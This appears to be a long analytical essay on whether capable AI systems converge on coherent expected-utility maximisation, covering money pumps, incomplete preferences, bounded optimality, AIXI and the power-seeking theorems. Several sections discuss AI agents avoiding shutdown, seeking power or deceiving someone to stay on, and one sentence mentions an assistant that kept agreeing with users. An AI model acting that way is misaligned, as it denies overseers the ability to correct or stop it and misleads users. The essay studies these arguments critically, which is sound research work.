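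One such key deals with gaps in a person's beliefs. Suppose someone thinks A more likely than B and B more likely than C, but has no opinion about which of A and C is more likely. Read literally, transitivity requires her to think A more likely than C. Under this key, she is at fault only if no way of filling the gap would make her beliefs consistent. So she is not at fault for lacking an opinion, but she would be if she also thought C more likely than A.

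A conclusion about how people ought to decide may also depend on an assumption that nobody regards as a norm. In 1983, William Gehrlein ran simulations that assumed every ranking of the options was equally common among voters. The results suggested that the more voters there are, the more likely majority preferences are to form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. This made some people worry that democracy was irrational. Christian List later proved that if the rankings depart from equal frequency in a suitable systematic way, even slightly, the chance of a cycle approaches zero as the number of voters grows.

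### From losses to coherence

Well-known arguments about the dangers of advanced AI rely on the convergence thesis. In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an agent can avoid "vulnerabilities", or ways of losing resources for nothing, only if a utility function can represent its preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, holds that a large family of theorems supports the same conclusion.

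Elliott Thornley sets out the argument for this view in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The first premise is that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies. The conclusion is that they will look like expected utility maximisers. Writers who accept this often infer that such systems will seek power and resist being shut down.

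The money pump is the usual argument for the first step. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 for any swap to something it prefers. It starts with A and 10 in cash. It pays 1 to swap A for C, another 1 to swap C for B, and another 1 to swap B for A. It now has A again but only 7 in cash, and it would pay for the same three swaps again.

Such preferences can be understandable. In an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a dean offers a choice of a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate will always give up a little money for a step up in rank, but prefers the lowest rank to the highest because it pays so much more. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract, and after three changes the candidate has paid $60 and is back at the first offer.

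An agent that knows about all three swaps in advance can avoid this by working backwards. If it held B at the last offer, it would pay for A, so accepting the second offer would leave it with A and 7 in cash. It would rather have C and 9, so it makes the first swap and refuses the second. It ends up with something it prefers to what it had, even after paying for it.

Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the simple pump, so he designs another. The agent starts with A and can pay 1 to keep it and end the trading. If it refuses, it is offered a free swap of A for B, and if it refuses that too, a free swap of A for C. It knows that it would accept C at the last offer, so at the second offer it would in effect be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first offer, it is therefore in effect choosing between B and A less the fee, and it pays. It could have kept A for nothing by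 refusing every offer.

Gustafsson means this as an argument about what rationality requires. He holds that being rational should not depend on luck, so a single possible situation in which someone's preferences force her to pay for nothing is enough to show that those preferences are irrational. He does not claim that money pumps are likely to arise, or that avoiding cyclic preferences is useful.

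The convergence thesis depends on agents actually incurring the losses. If an AI agent meets a money pump once in 100,000 trades and loses 3 each time, it loses an average of 0.00003 per trade because of its cyclic preferences. Training that rewards overall results would barely penalise those preferences. Milton Friedman's argument that competition removes firms which fail to maximise their returns is limited in the same way, since it applies only to mistakes costly enough to close a firm. An agent might also learn to refuse offers from strangers, which would stop the losses without changing its preferences.

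### Preferences with gaps

Thornley argues that the first step is false because no theorem establishes the result it describes. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem link expected utility to lists of axioms, and neither is about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, but they place no limits on that person's preferences. The complete class theorem does connect expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

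Completeness is therefore the assumption that matters most. Gustafsson's arguments for the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms also depend on it. An agent that has to pick something can still violate completeness, because there are two ways of having no preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. She has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

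A gap in her preferences could expose her to a money pump, but it doesn't force her to make the losing trades. Suppose she has the egg and a dollar. She doesn't prefer them to the album, so she might swap them for it. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, so she might then swap the album for the egg and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley suggests that she could protect herself by never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Having given up the egg with the dollar, she would refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

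This policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she thinks ahead. Suppose she turns down A to reach a choice between B and C. If she likes B less than A, the policy tells her to take C. That would go against her preferences only if she liked C even less than B. Both would then be worse than A, and she would have seen this in advance and taken A. Thornley concludes that an agent can avoid every money pump for completeness and still not be an expected utility maximiser. (A utility function over whole histories would fit its behaviour, as it fits any behaviour, but the argument about AI needs something more specific.)

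In a comment on the essay, Rohin Shah offered a small coherence theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and nobody can profit by trading it round a cycle of worlds. If it would pay 2 to move from world 1 to world 2, and 3 to move from world 2 to world 3, it must demand at least 5 to return to world 1. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles and falls far short of showing that the agent maximises expected utility. As Shah had noted, the theorem also assumes completeness, because it gives the agent a price for every move.

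The two largely agreed on the mathematics by the end, but Shah still thought that writers who left out completeness were summarising a theorem in plain English, as everyone has to, rather than making a mistake.

Another reply is that Thornley's policy is irrational. Suppose two collectors each face a choice between the album and the egg, and only one of them has just turned down the egg with a dollar. The policy forbids that collector to take the egg but allows the other to take it, although both can now get exactly the same things. Gustafsson holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get, so he would reject the policy. But a machine can follow an irrational policy, and if the policy protects it from losses, the threat of losses will not push it towards complete preferences. So even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, his view does not support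 the convergence thesis.

*Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (Doody 2019) raises a problem for the assumption that strict preferences are transitive. Suppose a coin toss puts the egg in one of two boxes and the album in the other, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. Each box is equally likely to hold the egg or the album, so the left one seems better. But however the coin landed, the collector does not prefer the contents of the left box to those of the right. Under a principle Doody calls Never Worse, she should then not prefer the left box. Doody argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with gaps will violate transitivity if it obeys this principle, which exposes the agents to a more serious money pump. Thornley's guarantee therefore covers only agents that do not follow Never Worse.

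### A design that uses the gaps

Thornley later used incomplete preferences in a proposal for AI agents that do not resist shutdown. Such an agent has preferences between futures with the same shutdown time, but none between futures with different shutdown times. Indifference between different shutdown times would not be enough, because any small advantage of staying on would lead an indifferent agent to resist. A small advantage is less likely to have this effect on an agent whose preferences are incomplete.

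Under some further conditions, Thornley's agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each shutdown time is. Suppose an agent in a factory values finished parts. If it leaves its off switch alone, there is a 90% chance that people will turn it off on Monday, when it will have made 5 parts, and a 10% chance that they will wait until Tuesday, when it will have made 9. Blocking the switch reverses the odds but reduces output by one part. An ordinary expected utility maximiser would block the switch, because it expects 7.6 parts if it does and 5.4 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each shutdown day. Blocking the switch gives it 4 parts instead of 5 on Monday, or 8 instead of 9 on Tuesday, so it leaves the switch alone. If blocking didn't reduce output, the agent would have no preference between the two options.

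To create the gap, developers would give the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same shutdown time, and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices. The agent would then learn to choose randomly between shutdown times. Thornley and his colleagues found that this worked well in simple reinforcement learning agents, but their result doesn't show how well it would work in systems that plan over long periods.

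The proposal depends on the gaps in a system's preferences lasting, and *Why Not Subagents?* argues that they tend to close. It treats a system with incomplete preferences as a group of subagents and argues that they will make contracts that complete the group's preferences. Suppose two subagents can each veto any change, and two offers are equally likely to come up. One would raise the first subagent's utility by 5 and lower the second's by 1, and the other would do the reverse. Each subagent would veto the offer that hurts it, so the group would accept neither. If they agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each has an expected gain of 2. With enough such agreements, the subagents would come to choose as if they had a single complete ranking.

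In the example, avoiding losses rules out some plans but does not complete the ranking. Accepting both offers gives each subagent 2, which is better for both than refusing both, so a system that plans ahead has reason not to refuse both. But accepting only the first offer gives the first subagent 2.5 and the second −0.5. This is better for the first and worse for the second than accepting both, so the system still ranks neither of these two plans above the other. Training might close the remaining gaps in the ranking for other reasons, but whether it does is a question for experiments.

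### Ideal agents and existing agents

In *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?*, John Wentworth (2019) distinguishes two reasons why AI safety researchers want a theory of agency. Those who want to design an artificial agent need an existence proof, which shows that at least one design has certain strong properties, even if most agents lack them. Those who want to describe organisms, markets or neural networks need a characterisation, which shows that every system with certain properties must also have some further feature. These initial properties can be weak but must be realistic.

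Wentworth's example is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that eventually gives sensible results with finite resources. He considers it a major advance in design, but it does little to explain existing agents, because bacteria and cats probably do not contain anything that works this way. He thinks AI safety needs both kinds of theory. A description of existing agents would help researchers work out what people value, and a theory of design would help them build a system that keeps those values as it modifies itself.

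Coherence arguments are attempts at characterisation, since they claim that every agent that avoids certain losses must maximise expected utility. Thornley's collector matters because a single agent that avoids those losses without maximising expected utility is enough to refute that claim. She would not refute an existence proof, which shows only that some agent has certain properties. A proof that an agent such as AIXI has excellent properties is an existence proof, so it does not show that other capable systems will resemble that agent.

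Alex Altair, who works in agent foundations, defends studying agents without experiments. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) describes the field as an attempt to understand the arrival of powerful agents, which has not happened yet. Such agents do not exist to experiment on, and Altair thinks creating them for that purpose would be far too dangerous. Altair also saw no use in experiments on the AI models of the time, because they did not show the phenomenon the field is trying to understand.

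Altair thinks that researchers already have the facts they need, including the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms work, but do not yet understand what follows from them. Altair compares their situation to that of Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936, and supposes that Turing did not need experiments to settle any difficulty. People also designed the first general-purpose programming languages before anyone had built a general-purpose computer.

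One reader, replying to Altair, points out that people and current AI models can both be studied, and asks why the theory would apply to the first powerful AI systems if it applies to neither of these. The reader adds that most elegant mathematics never finds a practical use, though computation may be an exception because few ideas have such a neat mathematical form. Another reader answers that thought experiments have often led to important discoveries, such as Einstein's work on simultaneity and Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal. The first reader replies that those ideas succeeded only because scientists then tested and corrected them.

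Altair's position is strongest if the convergence thesis is true and capable systems approach the ideal. Researchers can then learn about future systems by studying the ideal, much as Turing learned about future computers. But if the thesis is true, current models should already be moving towards the ideal as they improve, and experimenters can measure whether their choices are becoming more coherent. If it is false, theorems about ideal agents may still help someone who wants to build one, but they are a poor guide to what other developers will build.

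### Bounded optimality

It is unclear what it would mean for a real machine to approach an agent with unlimited computation. *Ideal agent* suggests that there may be no best agent among those that fall short of an uncomputable ideal, just as there is no largest fraction below π. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposes a different ideal, the best program for a particular machine.

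They represent an agent's behaviour by a function f, which gives an action for every possible history of what it has perceived. Let E be a set of environments, each with a probability, and let V(f, E) be the expected utility of the events that follow if the agent behaves according to f. A perfectly rational agent has the function

f* = argmax V(f, E), over all functions f.

"Argmax" means whichever f gives V its highest value. This definition ignores the machine, so f* may require an answer sooner than any program could compute it. Now let M be a machine and let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of running program l on M. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

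l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run.

Under bounded optimality, slow thinking affects the result. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would find the best move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time, so it is far from bounded-optimal.

Russell and Subramanian show the effect of deadlines with three decision procedures. The first takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and gives one worth 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and gives one worth 0.7. With unlimited time, the slowest is the best. Now suppose that the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the machine runs only one procedure. The slowest has a 30% chance of finishing, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure is better, at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. On a machine twice as fast, the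 slowest is again better, at 0.455 against 0.375. The right program therefore depends on the machine as well as the task.

Bounded optimality doesn't assume that the agent has unlimited computation, but it still assumes that someone has chosen the best program for the agent's machine. An eight-megabyte computer can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian do not claim to know which of these plays chess best, but they did construct optimal programs for simpler tasks, such as sorting mail with a limited set of decision procedures.

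For more complicated tasks, developers have no general way of finding the best program, and training is not guaranteed to find it. The claim that capable systems approach bounded optimality is therefore another convergence thesis and needs its own evidence. It also leads to different predictions. For example, players with limited memory can cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where perfectly rational players would not.

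### When getting closer makes an agent worse

Even if we accept an ideal as a standard, a step towards it may not be an improvement. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if an economy cannot meet one condition for the best possible outcome, meeting more of the others may make things worse. Suppose a monopoly pollutes a river and nobody can tax the pollution. Competition is normally one of the conditions for efficiency, but breaking up the monopoly would increase production and pollute the river more. Economists call this the problem of the second best.

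The two money pumps show that agents can have the same problem. Foresight is part of the ideal, but it does not always help an agent with cyclic preferences.

| Offers to an agent that starts with A | Without foresight | With foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Three swaps in a row, at 1 each | Ends with A, 3 poorer | Ends with C, 1 poorer |
| Pay 1 to keep A, or refuse and face two free swaps | Ends with C, having paid nothing | Ends with A, 1 poorer |

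In the second row, an agent without foresight refuses to pay for what it already has, refuses to swap A for B, and then swaps A for C, which it prefers. An agent with foresight foresees the later swaps and pays to avoid them, so it does worse by its own preferences than the agent without foresight. If such offers were common, a training process that kept only the changes that improved results would not give the agent foresight while its preferences remained cyclic.

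Moving towards the ideal of coherent degrees of belief can improve or worsen a reasoner's accuracy, depending on how she changes them. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8 and no rain a probability of 0.5, which add up to 1.3 instead of 1. One measure of inaccuracy adds the squares of her two errors, counting what happens as 1 and what doesn't as 0. Her score is 0.29 if it rains and 0.89 if it stays dry, and lower is better. If she changes her probabilities to 0.65 and 0.35, her scores fall to 0.245 and 0.845, so she is more accurate whether or not it rains. If she instead keeps the 0.8 and cuts the 0.5 to 0.2, her probabilities are also coherent, but her score on a dry day rises to 1.28.

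The philosopher Julia Staffel argues that it is worthwhile for imperfect reasoners to become more coherent, if they do it in the right way. A forecaster who knows only that her probabilities should add up to 1 does not know which of them to change.

Russell and Subramanian suspected that AI research had run into a similar difficulty. Researchers would design a program that could find the right answer given enough time, then try to speed it up. Russell and Subramanian believed, but had not proved, that such designs may be poor starting points for a bounded-optimal program. For example, if a chess programmer starts with a complete search and removes one line of play at a time, the program will keep losing on time until almost all the lines are gone. Meanwhile, a rival's crude program can already win games.

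## What happens to the predictions when assumptions are relaxed

Defenders of ideal-agent models disagree about what should happen when a false assumption is replaced with a truer one. If a model isolates a real tendency, its conclusion should survive in some form. If a model is justified by its predictions, a failed derivation matters less than whether those predictions still come true. If capable systems approach the ideal, the model's conclusions should fit those systems better as they gain memory and speed. Three results about ideal agents are simple enough to rederive under weaker assumptions: that rational players never cooperate in a game of known length, that AIXI does as well as any agent can, and that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

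### Cooperation in a game of known length

Two players of the Prisoner's Dilemma each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) describes a version in which both get 3 if they cooperate and both get 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player therefore gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

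If the two players play 100 rounds and both know the number, neither can retaliate after round 100, so both defect in it. Both foresee this, so nothing they do in round 99 can change what happens in round 100, and they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player finishes with 100 points, although steady cooperation would have given each of them 300. Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that every equilibrium of the game has this outcome. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only her own. In experiments, real players cooperate to some extent.

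The argument assumes that the players can carry out any strategy, where a strategy gives an action for every possible history of play. Halpern's *Computer Science and Game Theory* (2008) gives the number of strategies in an n-round game as 2^(2ⁿ − 1). Neyman remarks that writing out this number for 100 rounds would take more digits than there are letters in all the books in the world.

Neyman dropped only this assumption in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). His players still maximise their payoffs and know everything about the game, but there is a limit on how complicated their strategies can be. Each player is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its action, and that state and the other player's action together determine its next state. "Tit for tat", which cooperates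 in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, needs two states.

Suppose each machine has at least two states but fewer than 100. Two tit-for-tat machines cooperate throughout and score 300 points each. Against tit for tat, defecting for one or more rounds and then returning to cooperation loses at least 2 points. Defecting only in the last two rounds loses 1 point, and defecting only in the last round gains 1. The only improvement is therefore to cooperate for 99 rounds and then defect, which takes 100 states. The machine receives the same input in each of the first 99 rounds, so if it entered the same state twice, it would loop and never reach the state in which it defects. Neither machine has enough states to do this, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

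Constant defection is also still an equilibrium, because a machine facing a constant defector can do no better than defect. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* considers the case where both machines have at least as many states as there are rounds, but the limit on one machine's states grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the game. It shows that, as the game gets longer, the equilibria come to include almost every feasible pair of average payoffs in which each player gets at least 1. Experiments with people contradict the ideal model's definite prediction. What people do is compatible with the weaker model, but almost any other behaviour would have been too.

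Players can also cooperate in equilibrium when their machines have enough states to count the rounds. Roughly, according to Halpern's account of Neyman's theorem, if both machines have between n^(1/k) and n^k states for some k, a long enough game of n rounds has an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − 1/k points a round. For k = 3 and a game of 1,000 rounds, that range runs from ten states to a billion, and most machines in it have enough states to count to 1,000. They cannot use those states for counting because the players follow a pattern of moves so intricate that it uses them up. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this the main drawback of the approach, because such a pattern collapses if there is any noise.

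Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis proved that constant defection is again the only equilibrium if both players are machines with at least 2^(n−1) states, where n is the number of rounds. For 100 rounds, that is about 6 × 10²⁹ states. They also proved that if even one player is below a lower exponential limit, long games have equilibria close to full cooperation. Agents that come closer to the ideal therefore need not behave more like it, since a machine can gain a great many states and still have cooperative equilibria available.

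It is also unclear where a real computer falls on this scale. Ninety-nine bits of memory, or about 12 bytes, can be in 2⁹⁹ states, although a program that used all of them in an arbitrary way would be far too long to write. Any modern computer can easily count to 100. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) avoids the difficulty by reducing players' payoffs for using memory instead of limiting how much they can use. If there is any such reduction, however small, tit for tat is an equilibrium in a long enough game.

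Suppose a player's first bit of memory is free and she loses 0.2 points for each further bit. Counting to 100 takes 7 bits, so she would lose 1.2 points to gain 1. If she lost only 0.1 points per bit, she would count to 100, but not to 3,000, which takes 12 bits. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) considers a game in which only one player loses points for using memory. She plays tit for tat, while the other cooperates until the last round and then defects, so over 100 rounds they score 297 and 301. She could gain 2 points by defecting in the last two rounds, so these strategies are an equilibrium only if she would lose at least 2 points by counting.

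Russell and Subramanian read Neyman's theorem as a result about bounded optimality with a limit on memory rather than speed. Some of what economists have proved about ideal agents still holds under limits of this sort. Robert Aumann showed that perfect Bayesian reasoners who start from the same probabilities can't "agree to disagree", and Aaronson proved that this remains true when they can communicate only a little.

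### An agent outside its own world

Neyman's machines may be small, but nothing that happens in the game can damage them. The same is true of AIXI, the uncomputable agent that weighs every computable environment. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes the boundary that protects them. Four rules link the agent and its environment in a circle: the environment produces observations, observations change the agent's internal state, the internal state produces actions, and actions change the environment. In this model, no event in the world can change the rule that turns internal states into actions, but an anvil that lands on a robot's computer does change it.

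Suppose a robot run by something like AIXI collects cans worth 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.9, so that continuing to collect them is worth 10. It notices a can worth 5 inside a machine that would crush its computer. Taking that can is really worth only 5, because no rewards would follow, so the robot should leave it alone. But some of the robot's hypotheses may imply that rewards would continue as before, which would make taking the can worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. The others imply that it would receive no further observations or rewards. If the first group has weight w, taking the can has an expected value of 5 + 9w. This exceeds 10 when w is greater than about 0.56, and the robot then reaches into the machine.

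The robot has never been crushed, so it has no direct evidence about w. It might infer from times when something covered its camera that a crushed camera would send no picture. But each of its hypotheses must be a rule for what it will observe after each action, including actions after the crash. It can represent an endless blank, but not the fact that nothing would be left to choose the next action. It also cannot represent damage that leaves it running but makes it choose badly, because it assumes that its later choices will be as good as its present ones.

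AIXI can represent its own end in one way. Some of the programs it considers stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter pointed this out in 2016 and interpreted the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. Death then counts as a reward of zero for ever, so subtracting a constant from every reward can change whether the agent avoids death. A robot that gets 1 per step will avoid it, since ten steps alive are worth 10 and death is worth 0. If we subtract 2 from every reward, the same ten steps are worth −10, and the robot will seek death. In an ordinary problem with no end, this subtraction would not change the agent's choices.

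The claim that AIXI is the best possible agent also depends on the choice of programming language. AIXI initially gives more weight to simpler environments, and it measures simplicity by the length of a program in that language. A poor choice of language does limited harm to an agent that only makes predictions, since its predictions don't affect what data it receives, but an agent that acts may never see the data that would correct it. Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any computable policy, there is a language that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than some small amount of reward.

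Suppose a robot can get a reward of 0.1 per step by standing still, for a total of 1, or 1 per step by searching, for a total of 10. In some programming language, a very short program describes a world that is normal while the robot stands still but gives no more reward once it moves. If this program has 95% of the weight, searching has an expected value of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is less than 1, so the robot stands still. What it sees then fits this world and the normal one equally well, so the weights never change. The assistant that kept agreeing with users was stuck in the same way, because it never found out how they would take a correction.

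The theorem that no agent gets more reward than AIXI on average over its mixture of environments still holds. The motionless robot has the highest average because the mixture consists mostly of worlds that punish movement. Leike and Hutter also considered a standard that does not depend on the weights, under which a policy fails only if some other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. Every policy meets this standard. AIXI's optimality is therefore little evidence of how well it would do in our world unless someone can also justify its initial weights.

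Later work has given agents of this type some ability to reason about themselves. In 2016, Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein described a class of environments that includes the agents reasoning about it. They used a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can consult the same device, and that answers at random where any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Agents with access to it can learn to play well against one another. In 2025, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues studied versions of AIXI that predict their own actions as well as their observations, treating themselves as part of the universe they are uncertain about. These agents can recognise that others reason as they do, which makes new forms of cooperation possible.

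Both lines of work restore an agent's ability to reason about agents like itself. They still model the agent as a series of actions and observations, so they represent its hardware only by its effect on what the agent would observe next. There is no result for an agent that can be broken, edited or switched off comparable to what Hutter proved for AIXI, which is assumed to be separate from its environment.

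### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Writers on AI risk call survival and money *instrumental goals* because an agent may want them as a means to many different ends. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses this idea mathematically. It analyses what the optimal policy does in a Markov decision process with fixed states and transitions, under most of the possible reward functions.

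Suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of four outcomes, one of which is shutdown, and cares only about where it ends up. If the outcomes get the rewards 10, 6, 3 and 0 in a random order, shutdown gets the 10 in six of the 24 possible orders. In the other 18, the optimal policy avoids shutdown, so an optimal agent would avoid it three times in four. The result is the same for any four different rewards, whatever their sizes.

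The general theorem is weaker than this but covers far more environments. It concerns the versions of each reward function produced by rearranging its rewards among the states. If one set of lasting outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many of these versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, and conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid it whenever the agent could stay in some other state. This conclusion applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, an agent that cares only about the next step is as likely to prefer a step towards shutdown as one away from it.

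They define the power of a state s as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest expected discounted reward available from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The factor in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the agent is very patient, a state has a power of 1/2 if it leads to one lasting outcome, 2/3 if it offers a choice of two, and 3/4 if it offers a choice of three. In the example, staying on gives the agent a power of 3/4 and shutting down gives it 1/2.

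The option that gives an agent more power is not always optimal for most reward functions. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a power of 3/4 and going north-east to 2/3, yet north-east is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, for which going north is a detour. The two measures can differ because power is how well the agent can do on average, and the two-thirds figure counts only which route is better for each goal.

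### Dropping optimality

Few trained systems are optimal at anything complicated. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the result does not need optimality. It covers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a list of rewards, and produces a choice. The procedure is *retargetable* from shutdown to the other outcomes if, whenever a setting leads to shutdown, its numbers can be rearranged so that it leads to another outcome.

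In the example with four outcomes, for each setting in which the agent chooses shutdown, swapping shutdown's reward with that of each other outcome gives three new settings in which the agent chooses something else. Two different settings never produce the same new one, because undoing the swap leads back to a single original. At least three settings therefore avoid shutdown for every one that leads to it. This proves the 3 to 1 ratio without assuming that the agent makes the best choice.

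An agent that always picked its least preferred outcome would also end in shutdown in only six of the 24 orders. An agent that ignored its rewards and chose at random would avoid shutdown 75% of the time. Turner and Tadepalli count a random chooser as retargetable, and so as tending to seek power. Their theorem is therefore robust to almost any degree of irrationality, but it gives little information about motives. The result arises because the agent has more ways to stay on than to shut down.

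The theorem does exclude an agent that always chooses shutdown whatever its settings, which the paper calls "stubborn". But it can support opposite predictions about the same situation, depending on what the settings refer to. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player begins on a platform and can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose she will die unless she goes down the ladder. If the settings determine the rewards for the five possible first moves, four settings in five favour a move other than down, and she usually dies. If they determine the rewards for situations she could be in much later, most settings favour staying alive, and she goes down the ladder.

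The size of the effect also depends on which outcomes the agent's goals can distinguish. Suppose the reward could depend on any detail of the screen after 1,000 steps. The player can reach far more screens by leaving the first room than by staying, so the share of settings under which she leaves is close to 1. Now suppose the reward depends only on which items she has collected, and she knows how to reach three more rooms, which contain a sword. If a setting makes her stay in the first room for the key, swapping the rewards for key and sword makes her leave. This swap guarantees only that she leaves in at least half of the settings. Real goals probably resemble a list of items more than an arbitrary score for every possible screen.

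The result also depends on the agent's ability. The learning algorithm DQN could not find its way out of the first room, so no choice of reward would have made it leave. Go-Explore, which is much better at exploring, could be sent almost anywhere. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that present-day agents did not resist their designers only because they could not learn such complicated behaviour. This version of the convergence thesis requires only that systems become easier to direct towards many different results, not that they become coherent or optimal.

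A limited agent may also seek power in a different place from an ideal one. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between a left branch with two outcomes and a right branch with three. Two of the outcomes on the right can each be reached only by picking one particular action from an astronomical number, so the agent will never find them. Similarly, a person filling in a lottery ticket could pick the winning numbers, but we would not normally say that she has the power to win. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, an agent that knew everything would have a power of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right, so it would gain power by going right. The real agent has a power of only 1/2 on the right, so it gains power by going left.

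### Whether training draws goals at random

Both theorems count every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be much more likely than others in practice, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. If developers deliberately chose one of the six orders that put shutdown first, the agent would shut down every time, and the theorem would still be true. Turner and colleagues reply that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That is plausible when most candidates do encourage it, but the difficulty depends on the developers' search methods as well as on the number of candidates.

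A more basic problem is that the rewards used in training are not the same as the trained system's goals. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli cite Turner's own argument that reward changes a network during training, and so affects how it behaves in new situations, but does not ensure that it will try to maximise reward there. They explicitly speculate that different rewards would still instil different goals in a network, just as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change her priorities. If so, the training process as a whole might be retargetable.

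This reply assumes that swapping the rewards for shutdown and some other outcome would also swap how often training produces agents that choose each one. That is a stronger claim than saying that different rewards lead to different goals. The assumption may fail for a network that has learned from human writing, which already treats some outcomes very differently from others before it receives any reward. Such a network might accept shutdown under a wide range of rewards, or resist it under a wide range, and counting rearrangements of the rewards would not show which.

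Philosophers have questioned whether such theorems support conclusions about AI risk. J. Dmitri Gallow argued in 2024 that even if an agent's desires were drawn at random, rationality would favour only a few of the instrumental goals Nick Bostrom had listed. Gallow found a tendency to leave less to chance, to preserve one's present desires and to keep more choices open, but no general tendency to gather resources. Gallow concluded that this gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. David Thorstad argued the same year that the leading power-seeking theorems do not establish what people cite them for.

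Part of the gap comes from the word "power", which here includes keeping options open. An agent that stays alive in a maze does this without taking anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. Both papers also state they do not prove that future AI systems will seek power. Defenders can reply that a theorem about a typical goal still shifts the burden of proof, since anyone who expects a system to accept shutdown should be able to say what in its training makes it atypical.

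### What is left of the predictions about shutdown

Relaxing the assumptions affects the three conclusions differently. Constant defection is still an equilibrium, but it becomes one of many. AIXI's optimality does not carry over, because the theorem has no counterpart for an agent that is part of its environment. The tendency to avoid shutdown persists even when agents are not optimal, and by the Galilean standard it is the most successful of the three. But that result depends most on the assumption that all goals count equally, which Turner and Tadepalli do not relax.

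A small change to the example shows how much the result depends on that symmetry. Let the four outcomes have independent rewards, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and suppose that avoiding shutdown reduces the agent's reward by c, perhaps because it has to deceive someone or abandon part of its task. The chance that avoiding shutdown is still optimal is 3/4 − c + c⁴/4. This is 75% when c is 0, as before, but 55% when c is 0.2 and 27% when c is 0.5. Adding more outcomes raises the chance only up to a limit. With a thousand alternatives to shutdown and c at 0.5, the chance is still just under 50%, because half the time the reward for shutdown is above 0.5, the most any alternative can give after the reduction. A developer who can make resistance reduce the agent's reward enough can therefore offset an advantage that comes from the number of outcomes alone.

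Someone who knows a system's goal doesn't need to count possible goals. A robot that values only the cans it will collect, and understands that it can't collect any while it is off, has a reason to avoid shutdown, whatever goals other robots might have. If it instead values finishing one delivery, it has that reason only until the delivery is complete. Counting is useful to someone who knows nothing about the system's goals, but she should give it less weight as she learns about the training that produced them.

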